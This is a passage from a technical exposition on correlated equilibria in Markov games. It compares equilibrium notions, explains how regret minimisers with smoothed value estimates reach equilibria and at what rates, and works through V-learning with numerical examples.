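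A player 1 who sees the whole policy in advance knows before entering which concert the mediator will recommend. If it is Bach, entering earns 2. If it is Stravinsky, entering earns only 1, and stopping earns 5/4. Stopping in just that case earns

(1/2)·2 + (1/2)·(5/4) = 13/8,

which is 1/8 more than obeying, so the joint policy is not an NFCE. Averaged over the coin, the equilibrium gap is 1/8, but a player who has just read "Stravinsky" stands to gain 1/4. Anagnostides and colleagues distinguish these two ways of measuring an approximate equilibrium, and their stricter version requires the gain to be small after every possible recommendation.

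The example also shows why backward induction, which finds a CE of a known game, can fail to find an NFCE. Backward induction assigns the second stage its average value of 3/2, but a player who has read the whole policy never expects 3/2 from that stage.

The appropriate notion depends on how the recommendations reach the players. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of a traffic coordinator that sends each autonomous vehicle a complete routing policy before departure. The vehicle can inspect the policy before deciding whether to follow it, so the policies should form an NFCE. CE is enough if a mediator releases each recommendation only when its step arrives. With a shared seed, a player who also has a copy of their own policy can work out what it would recommend after any history, and the CE condition does not cover a player who does this.

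### Φ-equilibria of a Markov game

Strategy modifications fit the Φ framework if we restrict the map used at each history. Choose a set Φ_i of maps on player i's actions, and allow only those modifications for which

φ_{i,h}(τ_h, ·) ∈ Φ_i for every step h and history τ_h.

A joint policy is an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium of the Markov game if no player can gain more than ε through a modification of this kind. In *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2024) let the maps act on mixed strategies and require them to be linear. This matches the earlier definition of Φ-regret, and the linear maps include every replacement rule. Zhang and colleagues trace the study of Φ-equilibria in Markov games to Greenwald and Hall's work on correlated Q-learning.

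If Φ_i contains only the constant maps, the result is CCE, and if it contains all maps, CE. Adding the identity map to the constant maps gives a notion in between, in which the player may follow the recommendation at some histories and ignore it at others. This rules out the CCE with bad advice at step 2. The identity map adds nothing in a one-shot game, where a player who uses it has not deviated, but in a Markov game it allows the player to postpone a deviation.

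Maps built in this way are a small fraction of the maps on whole policies. In the stop-or-enter game, player 1 has two decisions with two actions each, which makes four deterministic policies and 4⁴ = 256 maps from policies to policies. A strategy modification consists of one of four maps at the first decision and one of four at the second, which makes 16. The profitable deviation is one of the other 240. It changes "enter" to "stop" when the recommendation at the second decision is Stravinsky, but a strategy modification's map at the first decision can depend only on the first recommendation. An NFCE deviation can depend on recommendations at later states, even states that the players never reach.

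### What the player remembers

The history τ_h contains the actions played, which may differ from those the mediator recommended. An earlier recommendation may therefore be unavailable to a strategy modification, which can affect whether a joint policy is an equilibrium.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether player 1 is told to play Stay or Go. Stay gives player 1 a reward of 0.8 and ends the game. Go leads to a state where player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2's choice of Left or Right, and 0 otherwise. In that state, player 1 is always told to play Left, while player 2 plays Left if player 1 was told Go and Right if player 1 was told Stay. Player 2's reward is constant.

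Obeying earns player 1 (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. A player who remembers hearing Stay can play Go anyway and then choose Right, and so earns 1 whichever way the coin falls. No strategy modification can achieve this. If it turns both recommendations into Go, the histories are identical, so the player matches only half the time. If it swaps the two recommendations, the player earns 1 after hearing Stay and 0.8 after hearing Go, averaging 0.9 again. The joint policy is a CE by Jin and colleagues' definition, even though a player who remembers the recommendations would gain by deviating.

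Von Stengel and Forges's correlated equilibrium for extensive-form games lets the deviating player remember earlier recommendations. Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, point out that this player can have exponentially many memories. After three decisions with ten actions each, there are 1,000 possible sequences of recommendations. The version now in common use stops the recommendations once the player has deviated, so the number of memories grows only linearly with depth.

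Morrill and colleagues instead limit what the player sees. At each decision, the player may follow the recommendation without seeing it, choose an action without seeing it, or see it and then choose. Allowing only some of these options at each decision gives a range of equilibrium notions, including several that players can learn efficiently.

The table orders the main notions for Markov games from weakest to strongest.

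| Notion | What the deviating player knows at step h | Allowed deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCE | The history, but no recommendations | Any policy of the player's own, for the whole episode |
| CE | The history and the current recommendation | Any strategy modification φ_{i,h}(τ_h, b) |
| CE with memory | The history and all recommendations so far | Any replacement for the current recommendation |
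| NFCE | The history and the whole recommended policy | Any other policy |

Each row allows every deviation in the row above it, so an equilibrium in any row is also an equilibrium in the rows above. A Nash equilibrium satisfies all four conditions, because a player's own recommendations contain no information about what the others will do.

### The form of the equilibrium policy

Definitions of equilibrium also differ in what the equilibrium policy itself may depend on. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, stress that a definition must specify both how the policies are encoded and which deviations count. Equilibrium policies commonly take one of four forms.

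| Form of the joint policy | What the recommendations depend on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-dependent | Seed, step and history | The output of V-learning |
| Mixture of Markov policies | Seed, step and current state | The average play of learners who use a Markov policy in each episode |
| Markov | Step and current state, with a fresh draw each time | The result of backward induction in a known game |
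| Stationary Markov | Current state only, with a fresh draw each time | The equilibria that Shapley studied |

A CE can be Markov, meaning that its recommendations depend only on the current state, and still not be an NFCE. The stop-or-enter policy is a CE, and it is Markov if the mediator tosses the coin on arrival at the second stage. It is not an NFCE if the mediator tosses the coin early and reveals the result.

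A mixture of Markov policies is usually not a Markov policy. As Farina and colleagues explain, one seed can correlate the players' behaviour across states and across visits to the same state. For example, suppose two players visit a single state twice. At each visit, the row player can play Safe for a reward of 0.6, or try to match the column player's Left or Right for a reward of 1 if successful and 0 otherwise. The column player's reward is always 0. One coin toss before the episode determines whether the column player plays Left twice or Right twice, and the row player is told to play Safe both times.

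Obeying earns the row player 1.2. A Markov deviation cannot do better, because Left and Right each match with probability 1/2. But a row player who plays Safe at the first visit, observes the column player's action and matches it at the second visit earns 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The mixture is therefore not even a CCE. If the column player instead tosses a new coin at each visit, the probabilities of each action at each visit stay the same, but the first action gives no information about the second, so obeying is optimal.

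The best response to a sequence of Markov policies is usually non-Markov, as Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) point out in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*. This limits the guarantee in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022). That paper measures swap regret against modifications φ(s, b) that depend only on the state and the recommended action, so low regret makes the uniform mixture of the players' past policies an equilibrium against Markov modifications. The Safe example meets this condition, although a player who watches the opponent can gain 0.4. Cai and colleagues therefore describe this notion as weaker than the CE defined above.

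If the joint policy is Markov, a player can do as well with Markov deviations as with history-dependent ones. A player who ignores the recommendations then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that some deterministic Markov policy is a best response in it, even among history-dependent policies. The same reasoning applies to strategy modifications if we treat the current state and recommendation together as the state of a Markov decision process.

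The definitions so far compare values only at the starting state s₁, so an equilibrium may recommend poor actions in states that the players never reach. Daskalakis and colleagues call a stationary CCE perfect if the equilibrium condition holds from every state. Players who learn only by playing from s₁ cannot guarantee a perfect CCE, because they may be unable to collect data about some states.

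The form of the policy also affects how hard an equilibrium is to find. V-learning finds history-dependent equilibria efficiently, but computing a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard even with two players.

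## Regret at each state, with payoffs observed exactly

The efficient way to compute a history-dependent equilibrium is to give each player a separate regret minimiser, or learner, for every state and step. The learner at state s and step h chooses only among that player's own actions. Its payoff for an action is the immediate reward plus an estimate of the next state's value, so it plays a one-shot game whose payoffs change from round to round. The player in the earlier example, who had to track 10^20 policies, needs only 20 learners with 10 actions each.

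The idea is easiest to follow under full-information feedback, where each player observes the exact expected payoff of each of their actions at every state, given the others' current policies. Cai and colleagues model this with two oracles, one that returns the expected reward of each action and one that returns the distribution of the next state. Each answer covers only one player's own actions, so this requires no payoff tables, unlike backward induction. In each round, every learner updates once, including those at states the players would rarely reach. T is the number of rounds, and the players don't have to play any episodes.

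### One round of learning

Round t has three steps.

1. Each learner outputs a mixed strategy π^t_{i,h}(· | s). The players randomise independently, so together these strategies form a product distribution π^t_h(· | s).
2. Working from the last step back to the first, each player updates a value estimate for every state:

V^t_{i,h}(s) = (1 − α_t) · V^{t−1}_{i,h}(s) + α_t · E[ r_{i,h}(s, a) + V^t_{i,h+1}(s′) ], with a drawn from π^t_h(· | s).

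3. The learner at state s and step h receives a payoff for each of the player's actions b:

u^t_{i,h}(s, b) = E[ r_{i,h}(s, b, o) + V^t_{i,h+1}(s′) ], with the others' actions o drawn from π^t_h(· | s).

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization for Markov Games*, wrote this algorithm with the much larger tables of Q-values. Cai and colleagues proved that the version above, which stores only V-values, produces exactly the same policies. This is because the update is linear, so averaging past Q-values at one step gives the same result as averaging past V-values at the next step and adding the reward.

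### Averaging values that keep changing

The number α_t determines how far a value estimate moves in round t. Estimates from the first few rounds can be badly wrong because the learners at later steps have hardly begun to learn. But if the estimates follow every change in play at later steps, the learners at earlier steps face payoffs that keep changing.

The usual choice is

α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t),

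which Chi Jin and co-authors introduced in 2018 for single-player Q-learning. Applying the update repeatedly shows that V^t_{i,h}(s) is a weighted average over all rounds j up to t, in which round j has weight

α_t^j = α_j (1 − α_{j+1}) ⋯ (1 − α_t).

With H = 2, the first three values of α_t are 1, 0.75 and 0.6, so after three rounds the weights are 1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for round 1, 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 for round 2, and 0.6 for round 3. Suppose a state was worth 0 under the first round's policies, 0.5 under the second's and 0.9 under the third's. The estimate is 0.69, while a plain average would be 0.47.

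In general, the weight of round j is proportional to j(j+1)⋯(j+H−1), a product of H consecutive numbers, so it grows roughly like j^H. Recent rounds therefore get more of the weight in longer games. When H = 10 and t is large, the most recent tenth of the rounds has about 69% of the weight. The changes in the estimates still shrink toward zero, because no estimate can move by more than α_t·H in round t. For H = 2, this bound is about 0.006 at round 1,000.

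The weights have another useful property. Adding up the weight of a fixed round j in all the averages from round j onward gives

α_j^j + α_{j+1}^j + α_{j+2}^j + ⋯ = 1 + 1/H.

For H = 2 and j = 1, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.05 + ⋯ = 1.5. An error made in one round therefore has a limited total effect on later estimates.

### The averaged policy

As in one-shot games, the equilibrium is a mixture of past play and not the final round's behaviour. The mixture has to match the value estimates, so the players draw a new round at every step. For each t and h, define a joint policy π̂_h^t for the game from step h onward:

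- The players use the shared seed to draw a round j between 1 and t, with probability α_t^j, and play π_h^j at step h.
- They then follow π̂_{h+1}^j, which means drawing another round, this time between 1 and j, for step h + 1.

The algorithm outputs π̂_1^T. With H = 2 and T = 3, the players draw round 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and use that round's policy at step 1. If they drew round 3, they draw again from all three rounds for step 2, with the same probabilities. If they drew round 2, they choose between rounds 1 and 2 for step 2, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. If they drew round 1, they use its policy at step 2 as well. Overall, they use the policies of rounds 1, 2 and 3 at step 2 with probabilities 0.235, 0.405 and 0.36.

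Under this procedure, V^t_{i,h}(s) exactly equals player i's value under π̂_h^t from state s. The estimate at step h averages the reward in round j plus the estimate V^j_{i,h+1} over rounds j with weights α_t^j. The policy π̂_h^t draws j with the same weights and continues with π̂_{h+1}^j, whose value is V^j_{i,h+1} by induction from the last step.

Drawing one round and playing its policies for the whole episode would be simpler, but the resulting mixture might not be an equilibrium. If round j were drawn, the value of continuing would be that of round j's policies alone, whereas the learners at step h responded to an average over rounds 1 to j. A deviating player could also infer from the first few actions which round the others were playing, as in the earlier example where one coin toss fixed the column player's actions at both visits. Low regret over whole policies would make this mixture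 an equilibrium, but achieving that regret is computationally hard.

### The recursion

Let δ_h^t be the equilibrium gap of π̂_h^t, which is the most that any player could gain by deviating from step h onward, starting from any state. For a CCE, the relevant regret at state s and step h compares the learner with its best fixed action, using the same weights as the value estimates:

reg^t_{i,h}(s) = max over b of Σ_j α_t^j [ u^j_{i,h}(s, b) − u^j_{i,h}(s, π^j) ].

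Here u^j_{i,h}(s, π^j) is the expected payoff of the strategy the learner used in round j. The symbol reg_h^t denotes the largest of these regrets over all players and states.

Suppose player i is at state s and deviates to action b without knowing which round j the others have drawn. Telling the player j before step h + 1 can only help them. From then on they face π̂_{h+1}^j, against which no deviation gains more than δ_{h+1}^j. The deviation therefore earns at most

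Σ_j α_t^j [ u^j_{i,h}(s, b) + δ_{h+1}^j ],

while obeying earns Σ_j α_t^j u^j_{i,h}(s, π^j). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

δ_h^t ≤ reg_h^t + Σ_j α_t^j δ_{h+1}^j, with δ_{H+1}^t = 0.

The gap at step h is thus at most the regret at that step plus a weighted average of the gaps at step h + 1 in earlier rounds. For example, let H = 2 and suppose the gaps at step 2 were 1, 0.5 and 0.3 in the first three rounds. With weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, their average is 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.43. If the regret at step 1 is 0.3, the gap for the whole game is at most 0.3 + 0.43 = 0.73.

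To bound the gap to a CE, we replace the fixed action b with a rule φ that changes each recommended action. The recursion stays the same, but with weighted swap regret. Cai and colleagues prove this version for strategy modifications that may depend on the whole history.

An ordinary learner can minimise weighted regret by multiplying the payoffs of round j by w_j = α_t^j/α_t^1 and dividing its step size by the current w_t. It can do this as payoffs arrive because w_j is the same for every t. For H = 2, the weights w_j are 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on.

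### Why the errors stay small

The recursion runs through H steps, and an error that doubled at each step would make the final bound useless. To see that this does not happen, average the recursion over rounds 1 to T. Each δ_{h+1}^j appears in the averages for rounds j, j + 1 and later, with total weight at most 1 + 1/H. Let D_h be the average of δ_h^t over the T rounds, and let R be the average of an upper bound on the regret at every step. Then

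D_h ≤ R + (1 + 1/H) · D_{h+1}.

An error at the last step grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H by the time it reaches the first, and this factor is below e ≈ 2.72 for every H. Summing the contributions of all H steps gives

D_1 ≤ H · [ (1 + 1/H)^H − 1 ] · R ≤ (e − 1) · H · R.

For H = 10, R is multiplied by 15.9, compared with 10 if the errors only added up. If the regret bounds never increase over time, the resulting bounds on the gap don't either, so the final policy's gap is at most this average bound. Cai and colleagues round the result up to 2H times the average regret bound.

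A plain average, with α_t = 1/t, would do much worse. Suppose that after t rounds the regret at every step is 1/√t. The average of 1/√j over the first t rounds is about 2/√t, so each step backward doubles the inherited error and adds 1/√t. After ten steps, the bound is 1,023/√t, compared with less than 32/√t under the weights above.

At the other extreme, α_t = 1 puts all the weight on the latest round. Errors then do not grow from step to step, but the weighted regret is the most a player could have gained by changing action in that one round. Low average regret does not guarantee that this gain is small.

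### Predicting the next payoff

Against an opponent who can choose any payoffs, no learner can make average regret shrink faster than 1/√T. If every learner uses exponential weights, the recursion therefore gives a CCE gap of order T^(−1/2). But the players here all use rules that change their strategies slowly, so next round's payoffs will resemble this round's. An optimistic learner takes advantage of this by predicting that the last payoffs will repeat and adding the prediction to its running total:

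π^t(a) ∝ exp( (η/w_t) · [ Σ_{j<t} w_j u^j(a) + w_t u^{t−1}(a) ] ),

where η is the step size. The rule belongs to a family called optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader (OFTRL). Its members choose the strategy with the highest total payoff, including the prediction, minus a penalty called a regulariser, which prevents abrupt changes. Exponential weights correspond to an entropy regulariser.

Leaving out the weights and some constants, the average regret of such a learner is at most

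(log A)/(ηT) + (η/T) Σ_t ‖u^t − u^{t−1}‖² − (1/(8ηT)) Σ_t ‖π^t − π^{t−1}‖².

Without the prediction, the middle term would contain the size of the payoffs instead of their change, and would be of order η. Balancing it against 1/(ηT) gives the usual T^(−1/2) rate.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues proved a faster rate by showing that the payoffs change little between rounds. Each player's strategy moves by at most 4ηH in a round, so with m players the payoffs change in proportion to (m − 1)η. The middle term is then of order η³. Balancing η³ against 1/(ηT) gives η = T^(−1/4) and a CCE gap of order T^(−3/4). Changes in the value estimates also change the payoffs, but α_t shrinks quickly enough that this adds only a term of order η/T. Reducing the gap tenfold takes about 22 times as many rounds at the rate T^(−3/4), compared with 100 times as many at T^(−1/2).

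In two-player zero-sum games, the same method finds an approximate Nash equilibrium at the rate T^(−5/6). Here each player can average their own past strategies at each state, which gives a Markov policy and needs no shared seed. A modified version with separate upper and lower value estimates improves the rate to 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. Yang and Ma later removed the dependence on log T.

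### An experiment with eager updates

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested what happens without smoothing, using a two-step zero-sum game with two actions per player. At each step, one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to avoid a match. A match is worth 0.1 at step 1 and 1 at step 2. The joint action at step 1 determines which of four states the players reach, but all four have the same payoffs. In equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/2 in every state.

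The researchers compared exponential weights with smooth value updates against independent natural policy gradient, which also uses exponential weights but updates values eagerly (α_t = 1). They ran both with step size T^(−1/2), for T between a thousand and ten million, and measured the gap to a Nash equilibrium. Over this range, the gap fell roughly like T^(−0.57) with smooth updates, a reduction by a factor of about 190, and like T^(−0.31) with eager updates, a factor of about 17. Optimistic learners with smooth updates achieved T^(−0.84), close to the theoretical T^(−5/6). The eager algorithm with a fixed step size of 1 did not appear to converge.

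The eager learners did well at step 2, where no later values could disturb them. Their strategies cycled around the equilibrium, as exponential weights normally do in such games, and their average strategies converged. But the cycles in the four states were out of phase, so the value of reaching one state instead of another kept changing. The learners at step 1 responded to these changes, which were large compared with their own reward of 0.1. In one run of a million rounds, a player's average probability of choosing the first action at step 1 was about 0.52 instead of 0.5.

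Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed the rewards to exaggerate this effect and chose the starting strategies carefully. They suspect a lasting bias at step 1 but did not prove it. The experiment shows that eager updates can be slow even in a tiny game, but not that they always fail.

### Correlated equilibria at a rate of 1/T

The derivation of the T^(−3/4) rate leaves out the negative term in the regret bound, whose magnitude grows with the learner's own movement. Payoffs change mainly because other players move, so when we sum the players' bounds, each player's movement contributes a positive term through the others' payoff changes and a negative term through the player's own bound. When the step size η is small enough, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones. Then η no longer has to shrink as T grows, and the sum of the players' average regrets is of order 1/T up to logarithmic factors.

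The recursion, however, needs a bound on the largest regret of any one player. A small sum of the players' regrets does not give this bound if some of them are negative, and external regret can be negative. In the earlier example where two players cycled along the diagonal, the row player's average external regret was −4/3. Swap regret is never negative, because one of the permitted rules leaves every action unchanged, so a bound on the sum also bounds each player's regret. Fast rates were therefore easier to prove for CE than for the weaker CCE.

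Cai and colleagues used this fact to reach a rate of 1/T for CE, up to logarithmic factors. Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024) independently did the same in *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games*. The best earlier rate for CE was T^(−1/2). Erez and colleagues had proved a rate of T^(−1/4) for their weaker notion, which covers only Markov deviations.

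Both algorithms use Blum and Mansour's construction at each state, with one optimistic learner per action and a fixed point that combines their strategies. The proof has to control how far the fixed point moves, and even tiny changes in the learners' strategies can move it a long way. Suppose there are two actions, the learner for action 1 plays action 2 with probability 0.001, and the learner for action 2 plays action 1 with probability 0.001. The fixed point is then (1/2, 1/2). If the first learner doubles its probability to 0.002, an absolute change of only 0.001, the fixed point becomes (1/3, 2/3).

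For this reason both groups replace the entropy regulariser with the log barrier, −Σ_a log x(a). The negative term in the regret bound then measures relative changes in each probability, which limit how far the fixed point moves.

This construction is also where the dependence on the number of actions comes from. With the log barrier, the first term of each learner's bound is about A log T/(ηT) instead of log A/(ηT). A player has A such learners at each state, which makes A² log T/(ηT). The negative term for the combined strategy is also smaller by a factor of A, so η has to be of order 1/√A for the cancellation to work. The bound of Mao and colleagues is therefore proportional to

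A^(5/2) · log T / T.

Cai and colleagues obtained a rate of A³ (log T)²/T. One of the two log T factors comes from averaging the regret bounds over all rounds, since the average of 1/t is about (log T)/T. Mao and colleagues avoid this factor by applying the weights directly, because the weighted average of 1/j over rounds 1 to t is at most (1 + 1/H)/t.

Neither result shows that CE requires polynomial dependence on A. The lower bounds on swap regret described earlier allow an adversary to choose the payoffs, so they do not establish how quickly players can reach a CE when they all run the same algorithm.

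### Closing the gap for coarse correlated equilibria

Mao and colleagues handled CCE differently, by dividing the rounds into stages. The value estimates stay fixed during a stage, so the learners at each state play an ordinary repeated game, and existing bounds on each player's regret apply. At the end of each stage, the players update the values and restart the learners. Each stage is longer than the last by a factor of 1 + 1/H, which again keeps the growth of errors over H steps below a constant.

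The resulting gap is of order log A · (log T)⁵/T. Its 1/T rate is asymptotically better than the T^(−3/4) rate of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, but their bound has a smaller logarithmic factor, (log T)^(3/4). If we ignore all other factors, the new bound falls below theirs only after about 10^32 rounds. In a small simulated game, optimistic learners with smooth updates also appeared to reach a CCE at a rate of 1/T, although Mao and colleagues had no proof for that algorithm.

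Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, proved a rate of log T/T using smooth updates and a modified learner. They adapted a method for one-shot games by Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina that deals directly with negative regret. The learner subtracts its own expected payoff from the payoffs of all its actions, so its adjusted payoff is always zero. In the analysis, it chooses a strategy multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1, and the comparison includes the option of choosing zero throughout, which also earns zero. Regret against this enlarged set is therefore the larger of the ordinary regret and zero. Because it cannot be negative, a bound on the sum of the players' regrets again bounds each player's regret.

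In the algorithm, λ is an adjustable step size. It stays at its normal value unless the learner has been outperforming every fixed action by a wide margin. In that case λ falls, and the learner changes its strategy more slowly. Each player runs only one learner at each state and doesn't need to compute a fixed point. The bound depends on A only through (log A)², so going from 10 actions to 1,000 multiplies it by about 9, while the CE bound of Mao and colleagues grows by a factor of 100,000.

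The table gives the bounds for general games, without constant factors.

| Result | Equilibrium | Gap after T rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | CCE | H^(11/4) · √(m−1) · (log A · log T)^(3/4) / T^(3/4) |
| Cai and colleagues | CE | m · H^(7/2) · A³ · (log T)² / T |
| Mao and colleagues | CE | m · H^(7/2) · A^(5/2) · log T / T |
| Mao and colleagues | CCE | m · H³ · log A · (log T)⁵ / T |
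| Yorulmaz and Basar | CCE | m · H^(7/2) · (log A)² · log T / T |

None of the bounds depends on the number of states, because every learner receives exact feedback in every round. The constants omitted from the bounds are so large that, for two players with ten actions each and two steps, the theorems guarantee a gap below 0.1 only after about 10 billion rounds for CE (Mao and colleagues) and 1.6 billion for CCE (Yorulmaz and Basar). Mao and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants. In simulations of games with two players, two states and two actions, both groups observed gaps shrinking at about the predicted rates.

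These rates also depend on exact payoffs. Cai and colleagues point out that players can approximate the two oracles with a polynomial number of samples. But sampling noise remains unpredictable even when the other players change their strategies slowly. Cai and colleagues describe the T^(−1/2) rate of V-learning as optimal for players who must learn the game by playing it.

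## V-learning step by step

Players who do not know the game must learn from the episodes they play. They visit only one state at each step, and each player sees a reward only for the action they took. V-learning adapts the method for exact payoffs to this setting. Each player still has a learner and a value estimate for every state and step, but an episode updates only those along its path, using sampled outcomes instead of expected payoffs.

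Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, introduced the algorithm for two-player zero-sum games under the name Nash V-learning. If the players have A and B actions, the best earlier methods needed a number of episodes proportional to S²AB, while Nash V-learning needs about H⁶S(A + B)/ε² episodes. With 100 actions each, AB is 10,000 and A + B is 200. Jin and colleagues extended V-learning to any number of players in 2021 and reduced H⁶ to H⁵. They published the journal version in 2024. Song and colleagues independently extended the algorithm to many players, as did Mao and Başar (2021) in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*.

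### One visit to a state

Before the first episode, each player sets V_h(s) = H + 1 − h for every state s and step h. This is the most a player can earn from step h onward, since no reward exceeds 1. A second estimate, Ṽ_h(s), starts at the same value. The visit counter N_h(s) starts at 0, and the strategy π_h(· | s) gives every action the same probability.

When the players reach state s at step h, each of them does the following:

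1. Draw an action a from π_h(· | s), play it, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Add 1 to N_h(s), and call the new count t.
3. Update the value estimate: Ṽ_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) · Ṽ_h(s) + α_t · [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t ].
4. Truncate it: V_h(s) ← min{ H + 1 − h, Ṽ_h(s) }.
5. Report the action a and the loss (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H to the bandit algorithm for state s and step h, which returns a new strategy π_h(· | s).

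The learning rate is again α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t), but t now counts visits to this state at this step, not rounds. The bonus β_t shrinks like 1/√t. The loss always lies between 0 and 1, because r + V_{h+1}(s′) is at most H. (In one passage of the 2021 preprint, V has a plus sign in the loss, which would penalise actions that lead to good states. The pseudocode has the correct minus sign.)

Players update step h before they reach step h + 1, so V_{h+1}(s′) contains only information from earlier episodes. An unexpected reward at the last step therefore takes at least H − 1 further episodes to affect the estimate at the first step. With exact payoffs, a single backward pass was enough for a reward at the last step to affect the estimates at all earlier steps.

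### Three updates with numbers

Suppose that H = 2 and a player with two actions, Left and Right, visits the same state three times at step 1. To keep the numbers readable, let the bonus be 0.4/√t.

| Visit | Action | r | V₂(s′) | β_t | Ṽ₁(s) | V₁(s) | Loss | New probability of Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Left | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
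| 3 | Left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

At the first visit α₁ = 1, so the starting value has no effect and Ṽ becomes 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. A player can earn at most 2 in two steps, so V stays at 2. The second update uses the untruncated estimate and gives 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.75 × (0 + 0.6 + 0.28) = 1.26. The third gives 0.4 × 1.26 + 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.23) = 1.54. The three samples then have weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, as in the earlier example with H = 2.

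### The bandit

The last column of the table comes from the bandit algorithm that Jin and colleagues analyse in detail, a version of follow-the-regularised-leader. It uses exponential weights without the prediction of the next payoff. Since the player sees the loss of only one action, the algorithm has to estimate the others. If the player takes action a and incurs loss ℓ, the estimates for this visit are

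ℓ̂(a) = ℓ / (π(a) + γ_t), and ℓ̂(b) = 0 for every other action b.

The new strategy gives each action a probability proportional to

exp( −(η_t/w_t) · Σ_{j≤t} w_j ℓ̂_j(a) ),

where the w_j are the relative weights 1, 3, 6 and so on for H = 2. Both η_t and γ_t equal √(H log A_i/(A_i t)).

Dividing by π(a) corrects for how rarely the player tries an action. An action with probability 1/10 and loss 0.5 would receive an estimate of 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which is right on average. Adding γ_t makes the estimates slightly too low on average but prevents very large estimates for actions with tiny probabilities. Jin and colleagues need this to prove a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average.

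At the second visit in the table, Right had probability 0.5 and γ₂ is about 0.59, so the loss of 0.7 becomes an estimate of 0.64, and the probability of Left rises to 0.59. At the third visit, Left does fairly well, but its probability falls back to 0.51 because the update assigns a loss only to the action taken. Individual updates are therefore noisy, and the algorithm relies on many visits to average out the noise.

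V-learning works with other bandit algorithms too. For a CCE, Jin and colleagues require only a high-probability bound on external regret with the weights α_t^j. For the algorithm above, the bound after t visits is

10 · √( H A_i log(A_i/δ) / t ),

where δ is the probability of failure. Losses are at most 1, so a bound above 1 says nothing. With H = 4, ten actions and a logarithm of 10, the bound falls below 1 only after 40,000 visits.

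### Why the estimates start high

Players cannot learn about states they never reach, and random play may not reach them. *Computation and Learning of Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Golowich, 2023) illustrates this with a single-player combination lock. At each of H steps, one of two actions moves the player forward and the other leads to a dead end. The only reward comes after H correct actions. A player who chooses at random gets halfway with probability 2^(−H/2), which is about one in a million for H = 40. Estimating the game from random episodes and then solving it would fail, because the data would almost never cover the second half of the lock.

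V-learning begins by treating every state as though it were worth the maximum. Visits to the dead end lower its estimate, while the next state in the lock keeps a high one, so the bandit shifts towards the action that leads forward. The bonus keeps estimates high while they rest on only a few noisy samples. With the bandit above, the theorem uses

β_t = c · √( H³ A_i ι / t ), with ι = log(mHSAK/δ),

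for some constant c.

These bonuses are much larger than those in the table. With H = 2, two actions, c = 1 and ι = 10, β_t is about 12.6/√t. The estimate at step 1 would then stay at its maximum of 2 for more than 150 visits, even if the sampled payoffs averaged only 1.

### What a player stores and observes

A player's table of V-values has HS entries, while a joint Q-table has HS · A₁A₂⋯A_m. For ten players with ten actions each, 5 states and 4 steps, that is 20 entries compared with 200 billion. Q-learning needs an entry for each action to choose between them. In V-learning, the bandit chooses the action, and it keeps running totals for only the player's own ten actions at each state and step, which adds 200 numbers per player.

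Each player needs to observe only the state and their own actions and rewards. Averaging r + V_{h+1}(s′) over the other players' actions and the next state, with player i's action a in state s fixed, gives the expected payoff u_{i,h}(s, a) that the player would observe under full-information feedback. A single sample can be far from this payoff, but it is unbiased, and a bandit algorithm can work with noisy losses of this kind. The other players' actions affect the loss but are not used in the update, so the algorithm depends on the number of players only through a logarithm in the bonus.

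The computation is also light. A visit takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations and one update of the bandit.

### Playing the output policy

After K episodes, the players have a sequence of strategies for each state and step. As with exact payoffs, the equilibrium is a nested mixture of them, but the players now draw from past visits to the current state instead of past rounds. To play the output policy, they use a shared seed as follows:

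1. Draw an episode k uniformly from 1 to K.
2. At each step h, observe the state s and count the visits to s at step h before episode k. Call this number t.
3. Draw one of these t visits, choosing the jth with probability α_t^j, and replace k with the episode in which it took place.
4. Play the strategy π_h(· | s) from that episode, and continue to the next step with the new k.

Suppose H = 2 and the players have trained for five episodes. At step 2 they reached state x in episodes 1, 3 and 4, and state y in episodes 2 and 5. When they play the output policy, the seed draws k = 5. They visited the starting state four times before episode 5, and these visits have weights 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. If the seed draws the fourth visit, they use their step-1 strategies from episode 4. If they then reach x, the seed draws from the visits to x before episode 4, which were in episodes 1 and 3 and have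 weights 0.25 and 0.75. If they reach y instead, the only visit before episode 4 was in episode 2, so they use their step-2 strategies from that episode.

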